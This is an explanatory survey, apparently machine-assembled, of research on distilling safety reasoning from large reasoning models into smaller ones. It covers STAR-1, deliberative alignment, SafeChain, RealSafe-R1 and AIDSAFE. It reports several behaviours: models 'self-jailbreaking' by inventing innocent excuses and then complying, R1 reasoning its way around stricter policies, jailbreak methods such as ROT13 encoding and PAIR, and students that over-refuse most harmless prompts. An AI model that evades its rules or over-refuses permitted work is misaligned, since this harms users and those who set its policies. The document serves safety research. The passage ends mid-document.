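# Distilling Safety Reasoning from Large Reasoning Models into Smaller Models

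## Reasoning models, distillation and how safety is measured

A large reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Since early 2025, researchers have collected the reasoning these models write when deciding whether to refuse a request, and have fine-tuned smaller open models on it. This is a form of distillation, in which a student model trains on text produced by a teacher model. Some students are chat models, which the training is meant to make safer. Others are classifiers that take a written policy as input and label whether content violates it.

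Students trained this way usually refuse more harmful requests, but researchers disagree about what they have learned. On the judgment view, the student learns to weigh requests against rules, including requests and rules its training never covered. On the style view, it learns to imitate the text of the teacher's deliberation, and picks up refusals as part of that imitation. On the latent-knowledge view, the student could already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and training only gets it to act on that distinction.

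### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes between receiving a request and giving its final answer. Special markers separate the trace from the answer, but the model generates both one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Some developers hide the trace from users. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made the reasoning model R1, shows users R1's traces and releases the model's weights, which is a large part of why so much of this research uses R1 and related models.

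The trace matters for safety because it changes when the choice between refusing and complying can happen. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that in a chat model without a trace, this choice has to happen by the first words of the reply ("Sorry, I can't" or "Sure"). In a reasoning model, it could happen before the trace begins, at any sentence in the trace, or in the step from trace to answer.

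### What the training rewards

Most of the work in this field uses supervised fine-tuning. The training set holds N examples, each with a prompt $x_i$, a reasoning trace $y_i^{\text{cot}}$ and a final answer $y_i^{\text{ans}}$. In the notation of Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the student $f_\theta$ adjusts its parameters $\theta$ to minimize

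$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log f_\theta\left(y_i^{\text{cot}}, y_i^{\text{ans}} \mid x_i\right).$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the trace and answer given the prompt. Write $y$ for the trace and answer joined together. Because the model produces one token at a time, the logarithm splits into a sum:

$$\log f_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t}\log f_\theta\left(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}\right).$$

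So the student scores well when it puts high probability on the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far. The formula has no term for whether the request was really harmful or whether the argument in the trace supports its verdict. It therefore penalizes a student for every token where its reasoning departs from the teacher's, even if it reaches the right verdict, and gives no penalty for reproducing a bad argument word for word.

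The verdict is also a small part of a trace, which can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, with perhaps a dozen for the refusal. Much of what the student learns to predict is therefore phrasing. Tokens that the student already predicts with confidence add almost nothing to the loss, so training mainly changes the student where it differs from the teacher, which may be in the reasoning or just in the style. Researchers can select for sound reasoning only by removing bad traces before training starts.

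Students may still learn judgment. Perhaps the easiest way to predict a careful teacher's next token across thousands of varied requests is to reason through each request as the teacher does. But a low loss is no evidence that a student has learned to do this, so finding out requires experiments on the trained student.

### How DeepSeek made the R1-distilled models

The students in most of these experiments are the R1-distilled models, six open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models, each for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples. It did not train the students with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives rewards, though it expected this would have improved them further.

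Mathematics and code make up three quarters of the 804,745 examples. The rest are science, logic and a "general" group of 177,812 examples covering tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. The breakdown has no safety category. The general group, part of which was reused from an earlier model's fine-tuning data, may include some refusals, but DeepSeek doesn't mention any.

DeepSeek gave R1 safety training in a second stage of reinforcement learning, rewarding harmless responses with a reward model built on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. But the roughly 600,000 reasoning examples used to train the students came from a checkpoint before this stage, and DeepSeek selected them for correct solutions. Yamaguchi and colleagues likewise find no documented safety training for the distilled models.

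The students' scores are about what one would expect from that history. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the whole R1 family on plainly harmful requests. R1 responded safely to 84.7% of them, its 70-billion-parameter student to 55.3% and the smallest student to 19.2%.

### How ordinary reasoning training weakens refusals

A low safety score does not by itself show that distillation made a model less safe. Five of the six R1-distilled models started from versions that had not been through the instruction tuning in which chat models usually learn to refuse. The sixth, with 70 billion parameters, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare responses from that original model and its distilled version, GPT-4o rated the original's response safer in 45.7% of pairs and the distilled version's safer in 32.3%.

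s1.1-7B allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model that does refuse harmful requests, on just 1,000 science, mathematics and puzzle problems with long reasoning traces. Xie and colleagues found that average reasoning accuracy rose from 40.2% to 57.8%, while the average safety rate over three benchmarks fell from 82.8% to 38.3%. The safety rate fell from above 94% to 38% or lower on plainly harmful requests, but only from 56.8% to 48.8% on disguised ones, where the original model was already weak. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that OT-7B, a reasoning model derived from the same Qwen model, gave harmful answers to more than 40% of the prompts in one benchmark.

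*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found that reasoning models trained on mathematics can still recognise harmful prompts as unsafe, even though they comply with many of them. The paper tested nine open reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on 313 harmful prompts. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the prompts, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%. When asked whether each prompt was safe, the three reasoning models checked still labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The paper therefore found a cause other than plain forgetting, in which the new training overwrites whatever produced the refusals.

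The traces suggest how both can be true. Often the model notes that a request is harmful or illegal, then supplies an innocent explanation the user never offered, such as that the user may be a researcher or the question may be hypothetical, and then helps. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get a model to comply with something it would otherwise refuse, but here the model produces the excuse unprompted. The stock phrases of these excuses did not turn up in the s1.1 training data, so the model cannot simply have copied them.

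To test whether the excuses affect the model's compliance, Yong and Bach went back to 102 hand-labelled cases, had the model rewrite the offending sentence until it no longer made an excuse, and compared the model's internal activations. The original sentences pushed the activations towards compliance and away from harmfulness, while the rewritten ones hardly moved them. By their count, self-jailbreaking explains only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model.

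Long reasoning traces seem to account for most of the loss of safety, more than the mathematics does. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) compared three models trained on 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces against the same models trained on the same problems and final solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed. Compliance with harmful requests rose substantially after training with the traces and much less after training without them. Self-justifying passages appeared in 67.3% of responses after training with traces, 31.0% after training without them, and 6.3% before either kind of training. The paper hypothesizes that long traces teach a model to keep looking for a way past obstacles, and that the model may then treat its own refusal as another obstacle.

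Yong and Bach repaired this by retraining s1.1-7B with just 50 examples of safety reasoning mixed into the original 1,000 training examples. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests, with no loss in mathematical performance. About 37% of its safe responses still had a self-jailbreaking sentence in the trace. In those cases the model wrote an excuse for complying but refused anyway, which is evidence against the view that the visible reasoning decides the outcome.

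### Attack success, safety and over-refusal

Studies in this area often report three metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts with which a model complies. The safety rate is the share of harmful prompts that receive a safe response. If the grader labels each response either "safe" or "unsafe", the safety rate is 100% minus the ASR. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses.

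The ASR means little without the ORR. Suppose two models are given the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and both assign the same suspicion score to any given prompt. They differ only in their threshold for refusing, which is high for Model A and much lower for Model B.

| | Harmful prompts refused | ASR | Safety rate | Harmless prompts refused | ORR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 of 100 | 30% | 70% | 5 of 100 | 5% |
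| Model B | 95 of 100 | 5% | 95% | 40 of 100 | 40% |

B is no better than A at telling the two sets of prompts apart, even though its ASR is one-sixth of A's. Lowering A's threshold would give it the same ASR and ORR as B. A model with B's ASR and an ORR close to A's would be evidence of better discrimination.

Real results can resemble those in this table. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled Qwen model with a version further trained on STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety traces that cite written policies. The safety rate on directly stated harmful requests rose from 72% to 100%, and the ORR rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. These results are compatible with a student that learned to judge requests but also became overcautious, or with one that only became overcautious.

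### Graders and benchmarks

Researchers usually grade these responses with another model rather than by hand. The grader is either a guard model (a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) or a general chatbot with a scoring rubric. Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic graders against human labels on 272 responses from reasoning models. Searching for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels 70.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% for OpenAI's moderation service, 80.9% for the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, and 88.2% for Meta's Llama Guard. Even the best grader was wrong on roughly one response in eight, after the researchers had removed cases that the human labellers found unclear. A gap of two or three percentage points between two papers with different graders is probably not worth interpreting.

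Safety scores also depend on whether the grader sees the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Yong and Bach, like Yamaguchi and colleagues, grade only the final answer. Others include the trace, which can hold harmful detail even when the answer is a refusal. Jiang and colleagues found an unsafe trace followed by a safe answer in 22.4% of the R1 family's responses to one benchmark. DeepSeek tested R1 on HarmBench without the company's external filter and reported a safety score of 58.0% with the trace hidden and 35.0% with it shown.

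StrongREJECT is a list of 313 plainly harmful requests (some papers count 310) on subjects such as hate, non-violent crime and illegal goods. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful requests. HarmBench is broader and includes copyright, so its overall score can mislead. DeepSeek attributed much of R1's poor HarmBench score to the model writing out song lyrics when asked. WildJailbreak contains model-written prompts that apply jailbreak tactics collected from real conversations to a request, and papers often use a sample of 250.

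A model's measured safety can differ greatly between direct and disguised requests. In DeepSeek's in-house tests, again without the filter, R1 answered unsafely 25.2% of the time when asked directly and 85.9% of the time when the same kinds of question were put in a jailbreak template.

XSTest is the standard test set for over-refusal. It pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones that look harmful, typically questions like how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program.

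### Four tests that could tell judgment from style

All three views predict that a student trained on safety traces will refuse more, so scores on familiar harmful requests cannot distinguish between them. Four other kinds of evidence might show which view is correct.

Unseen attacks are jailbreaks of a type absent from the training data. They should help distinguish a student that works out what the user is asking for from one that refuses based on surface patterns, which should fail when those patterns change. However, a student that refuses nearly everything also passes. Passing is not evidence against latent knowledge either, because a model that could already recognize harm before distillation may recognize it in an unfamiliar form.

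Unseen policies are a better test of whether a student model has learned to apply rules. If the tester changes a rule to permit something the training data treated as forbidden, or to forbid something ordinary, a student that applies rules should change its verdict. This change would not be expected from a student that has only memorized a style or relies on a built-in sense of what is harmful. The test suits classifiers that read a policy along with the content. It is harder to run on chat models trained with methods like deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trains a model on reasoning that cites safety policies omitted from the prompt.

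Harmless prompts that look harmful, such as those in XSTest, show whether a student model passes the attack test only by refusing everything. They also test the style view directly, because they contain alarming words but no harmful request.

Researchers can test whether the reasoning affects the answer by intervening on the trace. They delete, rewrite or replace part of it, let the model continue, and check the answer. In one example, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama model two different opening sentences for its trace on the same harmful prompt. When the opening treated the request as a problem the model was trying to figure out, the 15 continuations averaged 0.98 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1. All 15 scored 0 after the other opening, which described someone asking for this. The same two openings led to scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the 7-billion-parameter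 Qwen model, which was also distilled from R1.

That looks like style, which both students seem to have picked up from their teacher. A defender of the judgment view could reply that the two sentences differ slightly in meaning, since only one indicates that a person wants something. Yamaguchi and colleagues also drew the example from prompts where the outcome depended unusually heavily on the trace, so it shows that an opening sentence can determine whether the model refuses, but not how often this happens.

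## The case that policy-based reasoning traces teach judgment

A model trained only on requests and the right responses has to infer the rule behind the refusals. Suppose its training data includes a refusal to tell someone how to get into a neighbour's house without a key, and a helpful answer to someone locked out of their own. A rule about the owner's consent fits both examples, but so does a rule about the word "neighbour". More examples eliminate some of the wrong rules, but never all of them. A jailbreak is more or less a search for requests where the inferred rule and the intended rule give different answers.

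Adding a reasoning trace to the refusal shows the student which fact matters. The trace cites the policy against helping people enter a building without the owner's permission, notes that the user doesn't own this house, and concludes that the answer is no. If the student learns to check for the owner's permission, it should also handle cases outside its training data, such as a neighbour who has asked the user to fetch something, or the same break-in presented as research for a novel.

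The way researchers prepare the data also supports this argument. They show the teacher the policy while it writes the trace, then delete the policy from the training example, though the trace still refers to it. Because the loss covers every token of the trace, the student does best if it stores some of the policy in its weights and works out from the request alone which rule applies, neither of which is necessary when it trains on bare refusals.

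Judgment here means only applying a given rule to new facts. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes getting an AI to follow a fixed set of rules from choosing rules one would want it to follow, and argues that this kind of training helps only with following them.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI developed the method, used it on its o-series reasoning models, and announced it in December 2024. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) attributes the failures of earlier safety training to two causes. Models had to respond instantly, without time to reason through difficult cases. They also had to infer the desired behaviour from large sets of labelled examples, which OpenAI says makes poor use of data and puts the boundary between refusing and complying in the wrong places. Earlier methods used written rules only to produce the labels, and the model in training never saw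 the rules.

Deliberative alignment has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related prompts along with the text of the policy for the relevant category, and collects the traces and answers. A reward model that can read the policy scores them, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
3. It deletes the policy from each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.
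4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores the model's responses.

No human writes or labels the traces or answers. The teacher and student here are the same model, but only the teacher has the policy in its prompt, so fine-tuning moves the policy from the prompt into the weights.

OpenAI published a sample trace from o1, the first model in the series. The user writes in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and asks for a response that doesn't reveal the decoded message. The user is asking about untraceable payment methods for a porn site, so that the police can't find the owner. In the trace, o1 decodes the message, reasons that running the site might be legal but that hiding from the police suggests otherwise, compares the request with the policy on facilitating wrongdoing, identifies the encoding as a trick, and refuses. The encoded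 prompt contains no alarming words, so a model that had only learned to refuse such words would have had no basis for refusing it.

One hand-picked trace is weak evidence, but OpenAI also reported benchmark results. o1 improved on the trade-offs that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made between refusing jailbreak versions of StrongREJECT prompts and answering the harmless prompts in XSTest. A lower threshold for refusing can't produce that improvement by itself. OpenAI also reported strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training.

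The judgment view predicts this pattern, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policies. o1 also differs from GPT-4o in its reasoning training, and the reinforcement learning rewarded good responses directly. thezvi adds that the jailbreaks in these tests were essentially attacks on models without deliberative alignment. Attackers who target o1's reasoning may do better, and he notes that OpenAI is aware of this.

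### How STAR-1 rebuilt the recipe

OpenAI's data was proprietary, so other researchers had to make their own. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the data generation and fine-tuning steps but left out the reinforcement learning. They used public datasets, with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and five of the R1-distilled models as students.

The collection began with 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 datasets, two of which, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied about 84%. Many were near-copies of each other, so three filters comparing word sequences, word frequencies and sentence meaning cut the collection to 40,961. The same filters removed instructions that closely resembled prompts in the test sets.

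The researchers then wrote a policy for each of eight categories: harassment and hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, crime, misinformation, privacy, and intellectual property. They drew on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Each policy has an objective and a short list of rules. Under the three rules of the harassment policy, the model should refuse requests for hateful or harassing content, give factual context when someone wants to discuss hate speech academically, and ask about the purpose when a request is ambiguous.

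GPT-4o sorted the instructions into these categories and put any that fitted none of them into a group called "Other", which the researchers dropped. This group contained harmless requests that had been included by mistake and borderline requests, such as those about political topics that countries treat differently.

R1 received each remaining instruction with the matching policy. It was prompted to cite the relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning, leave out the irrelevant parts, and decide whether to refuse, comply or give a safe version of an answer. It was also told to treat the policies "as your memory, not as input from the user", which suits a student model that won't have them in its prompt. The finished training example contains only the instruction, the trace and the answer.

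GPT-4o then graded each example from 0 to 10 on three criteria: whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace used only the relevant rules and drew on their content, and whether the reasoning was logical and consistent with the answer. The researchers kept only the 2,368 examples, about 6%, that scored 10 on all three.

The last step reduced these to 1,000 while keeping a mix of sources and categories. The researchers give each example a discard probability, $D$. Write $s$ for the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and $c$ for the share that belong to the same category. When neither share is below average,

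$$D = s \times c,$$

and when either share is below average, $D = 0$.

Suppose a small pool has 100 examples from four sources (with 40, 30, 20 and 10 examples) and five categories (with 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10). The average share is 0.25 for a source and 0.20 for a category. An example from the largest source and the largest category has a value of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12. One from the second-largest source and the second-largest category has a value of 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. One from the largest source but the smallest category has a value of 0, because its category has a below-average share. The procedure removes the example with the highest value, recalculates the shares, and repeats until 1,000 are left, so it isn't random, despite its name.

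### One request through the pipeline

In one example from the final dataset, a user asks for help finding out where witnesses live or work in order to harass or threaten them. R1's trace restates the request, identifies the harassment policy as relevant, and cites "Section 1" as calling for refusal of any request that involves attacking or threatening individuals. It notes that the user's intent is clear, considers and rejects redirecting the user, and settles on a firm refusal with a remark about respecting other people's privacy and safety. The student model trains on this text without the policies in its context, so it has to learn what Section 1 contains.

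But Section 1 doesn't quite contain that. The rule covers requests for hateful or harassing content, with an insult about a protected group as its example, whereas this user wants addresses. R1 extended the rule to a case its wording doesn't mention. A defender of the judgment view could fairly call this judgment, since the extension is obviously in the spirit of the policy. But the trace also attributes something to the policy that isn't there, and GPT-4o still gave the trace full marks.

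The filter depends on more than the verdict. The conference version of *STAR-1* (2026) gives the example of a request for help writing a deceptive email to steal banking details. R1 rightly refuses, but GPT-4o gives the example 9 for safety, 7 for its use of the policy and 8 for its reasoning. The researchers would discard it under the all-tens rule.

### What STAR-1 did to safety and reasoning

Training takes little compute. Wang and colleagues made five passes over the 1,000 examples, which took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards for the 8-billion-parameter student. The table shows average safety rates over StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench, WildJailbreak and WildChat (here, toxic requests from real ChatGPT conversations), and average accuracy over five reasoning benchmarks. The "chat model" column shows results for the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same family and size.

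| Student size | Safety, chat model | Safety, R1-distilled | Safety after STAR-1 | Reasoning, R1-distilled | Reasoning after STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 81.6% | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 80.7% | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| 8B | 85.0% | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 86.5% | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 88.0% | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

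The gain shrinks from 54.5 points for the smallest student to 27.7 for the largest, which had less room to improve. All five students are safer than the chat model of the same size, mostly because they handle disguised requests better. At 7 billion parameters, the STAR-1 student scores slightly higher than the chat model on StrongREJECT (99.0% vs. 95.5%) and much higher on WildJailbreak (87.6% vs. 57.2%).

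Reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points on average, though the largest student improved slightly. The 7-billion-parameter student lost the most, including 5.5 points on the programming benchmark HumanEval and 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also lost 6.7 points on AIME 2024, but that amounts to only two of the benchmark's 30 problems.

All 1,033 prompts in the four safety benchmarks are harmful, so they can't reveal over-refusal. The training data also contains only harmful instructions, and the researchers had removed the borderline ones. The rules about academic discussion and ambiguous requests, which seem to call for the most judgment, therefore can't have been applied often. The sharp rise in over-refusal after STAR-1 training, described earlier, is what one might expect from such data, and Wang and colleagues later added harmless examples to reduce it.

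WildJailbreak comes closest to a test of unfamiliar cases, but it is also one of the 18 training sources. The filters removed near-duplicates of the test prompts, but the remaining training examples may still use the same tactics. The researchers also didn't change any of the policies between training and testing. With only eight policies, a student could learn to recognize the topic of a request, name the matching policy and refuse, without checking whether the facts of the request break the rule.

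### Traces that cite no policy

If policy citations teach judgment, students should do worse with traces that lack them. Jiang and colleagues' SafeChain training set allows a rough comparison because its teacher model saw no policy. They took 50,000 WildJailbreak prompts, half of them harmless, and had the teacher, the 70-billion-parameter R1-distilled model, respond to each one five times. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, then chose one of the five at random. This produced 40,000 examples, 55% of them with harmless prompts.

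Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter student on all 40,000 SafeChain examples and measured an average safety rate of 70.6%, compared with 93.3% for STAR-1's 1,000. Training on a random 1,000 from SafeChain gave 67.1%. They credit STAR-1's advantage to its policy-based reasoning and strict filtering. That may be right, but the datasets differ in other ways that could matter as much. SafeChain's teacher is less safe than R1, STAR-1's teacher, at least on direct requests. More than half of SafeChain's examples show compliance with harmless requests, and none of STAR-1's do. SafeChain kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, so the remaining harmful prompts were probably the ones that were easiest for its teacher to refuse.

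A comparison within STAR-1 removes most of these differences. Wang and colleagues also trained students on 1,000 examples that GPT-4o had scored 7.7 on average. The teacher and policies were the same, but the safety rate was 83.9% at 7 billion parameters and 76.0% at 1.5 billion, about nine and 14 points below the results with the top-scoring examples. So the quality of the examples matters, but it isn't clear that the quality of the reasoning does, because safety was one of the grading criteria and the lower-scoring set may simply have contained worse answers.

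Another result from Jiang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the judgment view. They made a second version of SafeChain with the same 40,000 prompts and ordinary safe answers from GPT-3.5, but no traces or policies. The 7-billion-parameter student trained on these answers reached 95.2% on StrongREJECT and 96.8% on WildJailbreak. The same student trained on STAR-1 reached 99.0% and 87.6%. Plain examples apparently leave a student less to guess than the judgment view implies, at least when there are tens of thousands of them and the test attacks come from the same collection as the training prompts.

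Training on the plain answers did more damage to the student's programming ability. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, while training on SafeChain's traces left it at 39.6%. Wang and colleagues found that training on STAR-1's answers without the traces also made students safer, though by less than training on the full examples. Policy-based traces may therefore help more by needing little data and preserving reasoning ability than by teaching a different kind of refusal.

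### When the teacher argues with the policy

The judgment view also depends on the teacher applying its policies faithfully. In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that R1, when given safety policies, sometimes reasoned at length to get around the stricter ones and justified an unsafe request by assigning it to a less restrictive category. A student that imitates such traces learns to evade rules. STAR-1's strict filter may have caught traces like this, but Zhang and colleagues chose not to use policies.

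They selected only requests that R1 should clearly refuse, and gave it a single general instruction to watch for illegal or unethical risks while thinking, refuse with words like "sorry" if a risk was very apparent, and otherwise do what the user asked. After removing responses without an explicit refusal, they had 10,000 traces for direct requests and 5,000 for jailbreaks. They fine-tuned five R1-distilled models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, for one pass over this data.

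StrongREJECT grades responses from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. On its unmodified prompts, the students had scored between 0.25 and 0.62, and all five now scored 0.00. Under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewriting a request until it works, the largest student's score fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The students also kept their general ability, with changes in average score over five benchmarks of reasoning and truthfulness ranging from a 0.1-point drop to a 2.4-point gain.

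The XSTest results are less favorable, particularly for the 7-billion-parameter student. Training raised its rate of full refusals on harmless prompts from 8.4% to 88.8%. It fully refused 98.0% of harmful prompts, so it could barely tell the two kinds apart. The 32-billion-parameter student distinguished them much better, refusing 81.0% of harmful prompts and 18.8% of harmless ones. Yet the smaller student looks safer on every test in the paper that uses only harmful prompts, except plain StrongREJECT, where they tie. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of harmless prompts as slight, which their own numbers don't support.

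None of this counts directly against policy-based traces, since R1 cited no policies here, but STAR-1's headline results also come only from harmful prompts.

### AIDSAFE and the quality of the reasoning

Better evidence for the judgment view comes from Amazon. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, present a method called AIDSAFE, which needs no reasoning model as teacher. Several copies of Mixtral 8x22B, an ordinary open chat model, produce each trace together:

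1. One copy lists the user's possible intentions, both innocent and malicious.
2. Another drafts a trace and an answer under five short policies, on hate and violence, fraud, physical harm, illegal activity, and being helpful and respectful.
3. Two copies take turns correcting and extending the reasoning until they agree or run out of rounds.
4. A final copy, the refiner, removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or inconsistent with the policies.

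The refiner is meant partly to prevent over-refusal, which the researchers think student models can learn from traces that keep repeating the same worries.

They generated traces for 5,000 prompts from BeaverTails and 5,000 general prompts, then used 90% of the traces to train two chat models: Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no safety training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which did. For comparison, they trained the same models on the ordinary safe answers that came with the prompts. The jailbreak column below covers StrongREJECT requests placed in 12 known jailbreak templates, and MMLU is a general knowledge test.

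| Model and training | Safe on WildChat | Safe on jailbreaks | XSTest harmless prompts answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 31.0% | 51.1% | 98.8% | 35.4% |
| Mistral, plain safe answers | 33.5% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 31.4% |
| Mistral, AIDSAFE | 86.0% | 94.0% | 91.8% | 34.5% |
| Qwen, original | 95.5% | 72.8% | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen, plain safe answers | 59.4% | 59.5% | 98.0% | 55.7% |
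| Qwen, AIDSAFE | 96.5% | 95.4% | 93.6% | 60.5% |

Kumarage and colleagues did not train either model on jailbreaks, so the jailbreak results are a real case of generalization. Mistral also did better on both harmful and harmless prompts when trained on the traces than on the plain answers, which a change in refusal threshold alone can't explain. The evidence from Qwen is weaker. The traces made it safer than the plain answers did, but it refused more harmless prompts and scored 15 points lower on MMLU than the original model. The plain answers came from the existing datasets, while Mixtral wrote both the traces and the answers that went with them, so better answers may explain some of the difference.

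In another experiment, Kumarage and colleagues had a single Mixtral model write the traces and answers under the same policies, without AIDSAFE's discussion or refiner. Claude 3 Sonnet graded these traces 3.85 out of 5 for faithfulness to the policies, compared with 4.27 for AIDSAFE's. Students trained on the single-model traces were about as safe as the AIDSAFE students but refused significantly more harmless prompts. The paper suggests that these students overfitted to incomplete, superficial reasoning about the policies. The teacher model and policies were the same for both sets of traces, so applying the policies more carefully seems to have produced students that are better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, though the refiner's removal of repetition could also account for some of the improvement.

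On the judgment view, traces teach by stating a rule and by showing its use, but the two may not be equally important. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compared long, detailed safety codes with simple codes accompanied by illustrative cases in open models. Referring to the detailed codes made models consistently less helpful and only sometimes less harmful. Training on the simple codes with cases produced safer behaviour that was more robust and generalized better. The paper's final method uses reinforcement learning on reasoning the model wrote itself, so the result may not fully apply to distillation. Still, it suggests that datasets like STAR-1 might benefit more from varied and difficult cases, including the borderline ones that Wang and colleagues excluded, than from longer policies.

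## The case that students copy only the form of the reasoning

A student trained on safety traces learns to write that a request falls under the harassment policy, that the user's intent is unclear and that the possible harm outweighs the benefit. It can learn to write these sentences in order and end with a refusal without basing the refusal on their content or learning why one step leads to the next. For example, it might recognise a suspicious request by its wording, write a paragraph of deliberation because the teacher did so after such requests, and refuse because such paragraphs usually ended in a refusal.

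*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect students to copy only the form of the reasoning. A teacher trained with reinforcement learning keeps a long line of reasoning because it helped the teacher reach a rewarded answer. A student fine-tuned on the resulting text gets no signal about which steps mattered.

Students sometimes copy text that makes no sense in their own situation. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) describes mathematics students whose teacher could see extra information, such as a worked solution. The students saw only the question at test time but still wrote phrases like "the given solution". In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), students set to answer directly often wrote the marker that closes a reasoning trace without having opened one, in up to 69.9% of responses. If a safety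 student cites "Section 1" of a policy missing from its prompt, the citation alone doesn't show whether the student memorized the section or is just repeating a phrase.

### Thinking at length without the teacher's sense of difficulty

The title of Hu and colleagues' paper contrasts two Chinese sayings, one about a man who copies the way people walk in Handan and forgets his own walk, and the other about a dye that is bluer than the plant it comes from. To find out which fits distillation, they tested whether models reason longer on problems that take people longer. They gave arithmetic, logic and everyday causal problems with known human response times to 14 models, including R1, the six students distilled from it and each student's instruction-tuned chat counterpart. For each model, they correlated the logarithm of the number of tokens it used on a problem with the logarithm of the human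 response time.

| Models | Average correlation with human times | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| R1-distilled students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Corresponding chat models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students used about as many tokens as R1 overall, but distributed them differently across problems. Hu and colleagues conclude that distillation multiplies a model's usual output length by about 2.44, regardless of the problem's difficulty. But they calculated that figure from average tokens per correct answer, so it doesn't show that the multiplier is the same for easy and hard problems. They also call the chat models "pre-distillation" baselines, but most of the students started from other versions, so the drop from 0.53 to 0.34 is mostly a difference between related models, not a change in the same model after distillation.

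On syllogisms, the students averaged 96.4% accuracy and the chat models 83.9%, which is hard to explain if the students had copied only the form of the reasoning. They do seem to lack R1's ability to judge how much reasoning a problem needs. That could matter for safety too, since a disguised harmful request needs closer examination than an overt one.

Some students keep reasoning and never give an answer. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "formalistic long-time thinking" for cases where a small model mechanically repeats a large model's reasoning patterns. In one example, a distilled model had to describe a computer science major without using the words "computer" or "science". It soon mentioned learning to design and develop software, which would have been an acceptable answer, but kept adding alternatives ("Wait, perhaps I could say") and never answered.

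Yin and colleagues also measured how often this kind of failure occurred after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. On Chinese instruction-following tasks, 32.3% of outputs were ineffective when the better responses were long, compared with 1.9% when they were short. In preliminary experiments, they found that length had no such effect in supervised fine-tuning, so these percentages may not apply to most safety students.

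The damage is clearer in very small students. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on mathematics solutions from teachers that ranged from a full reasoning model to one that answers briefly. The students' use of words like "wait" closely followed their teacher's. But in 41 of the 54 combinations of teacher and student, the student scored lower than it had before this training. Copied thinking can't be the whole cause, because scores also fell in six of the nine cases with the briefest teachers.

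Kim and colleagues then deleted part of the weight change from training. This removed at least 90% of the reflective words and left mostly short, complete solutions, as one would expect if the student stored the style separately from its ability to solve problems. However, for most combinations of teacher and student, deleting random parts of the same size often worked nearly as well.

### Borrowing the style of a reasoning model

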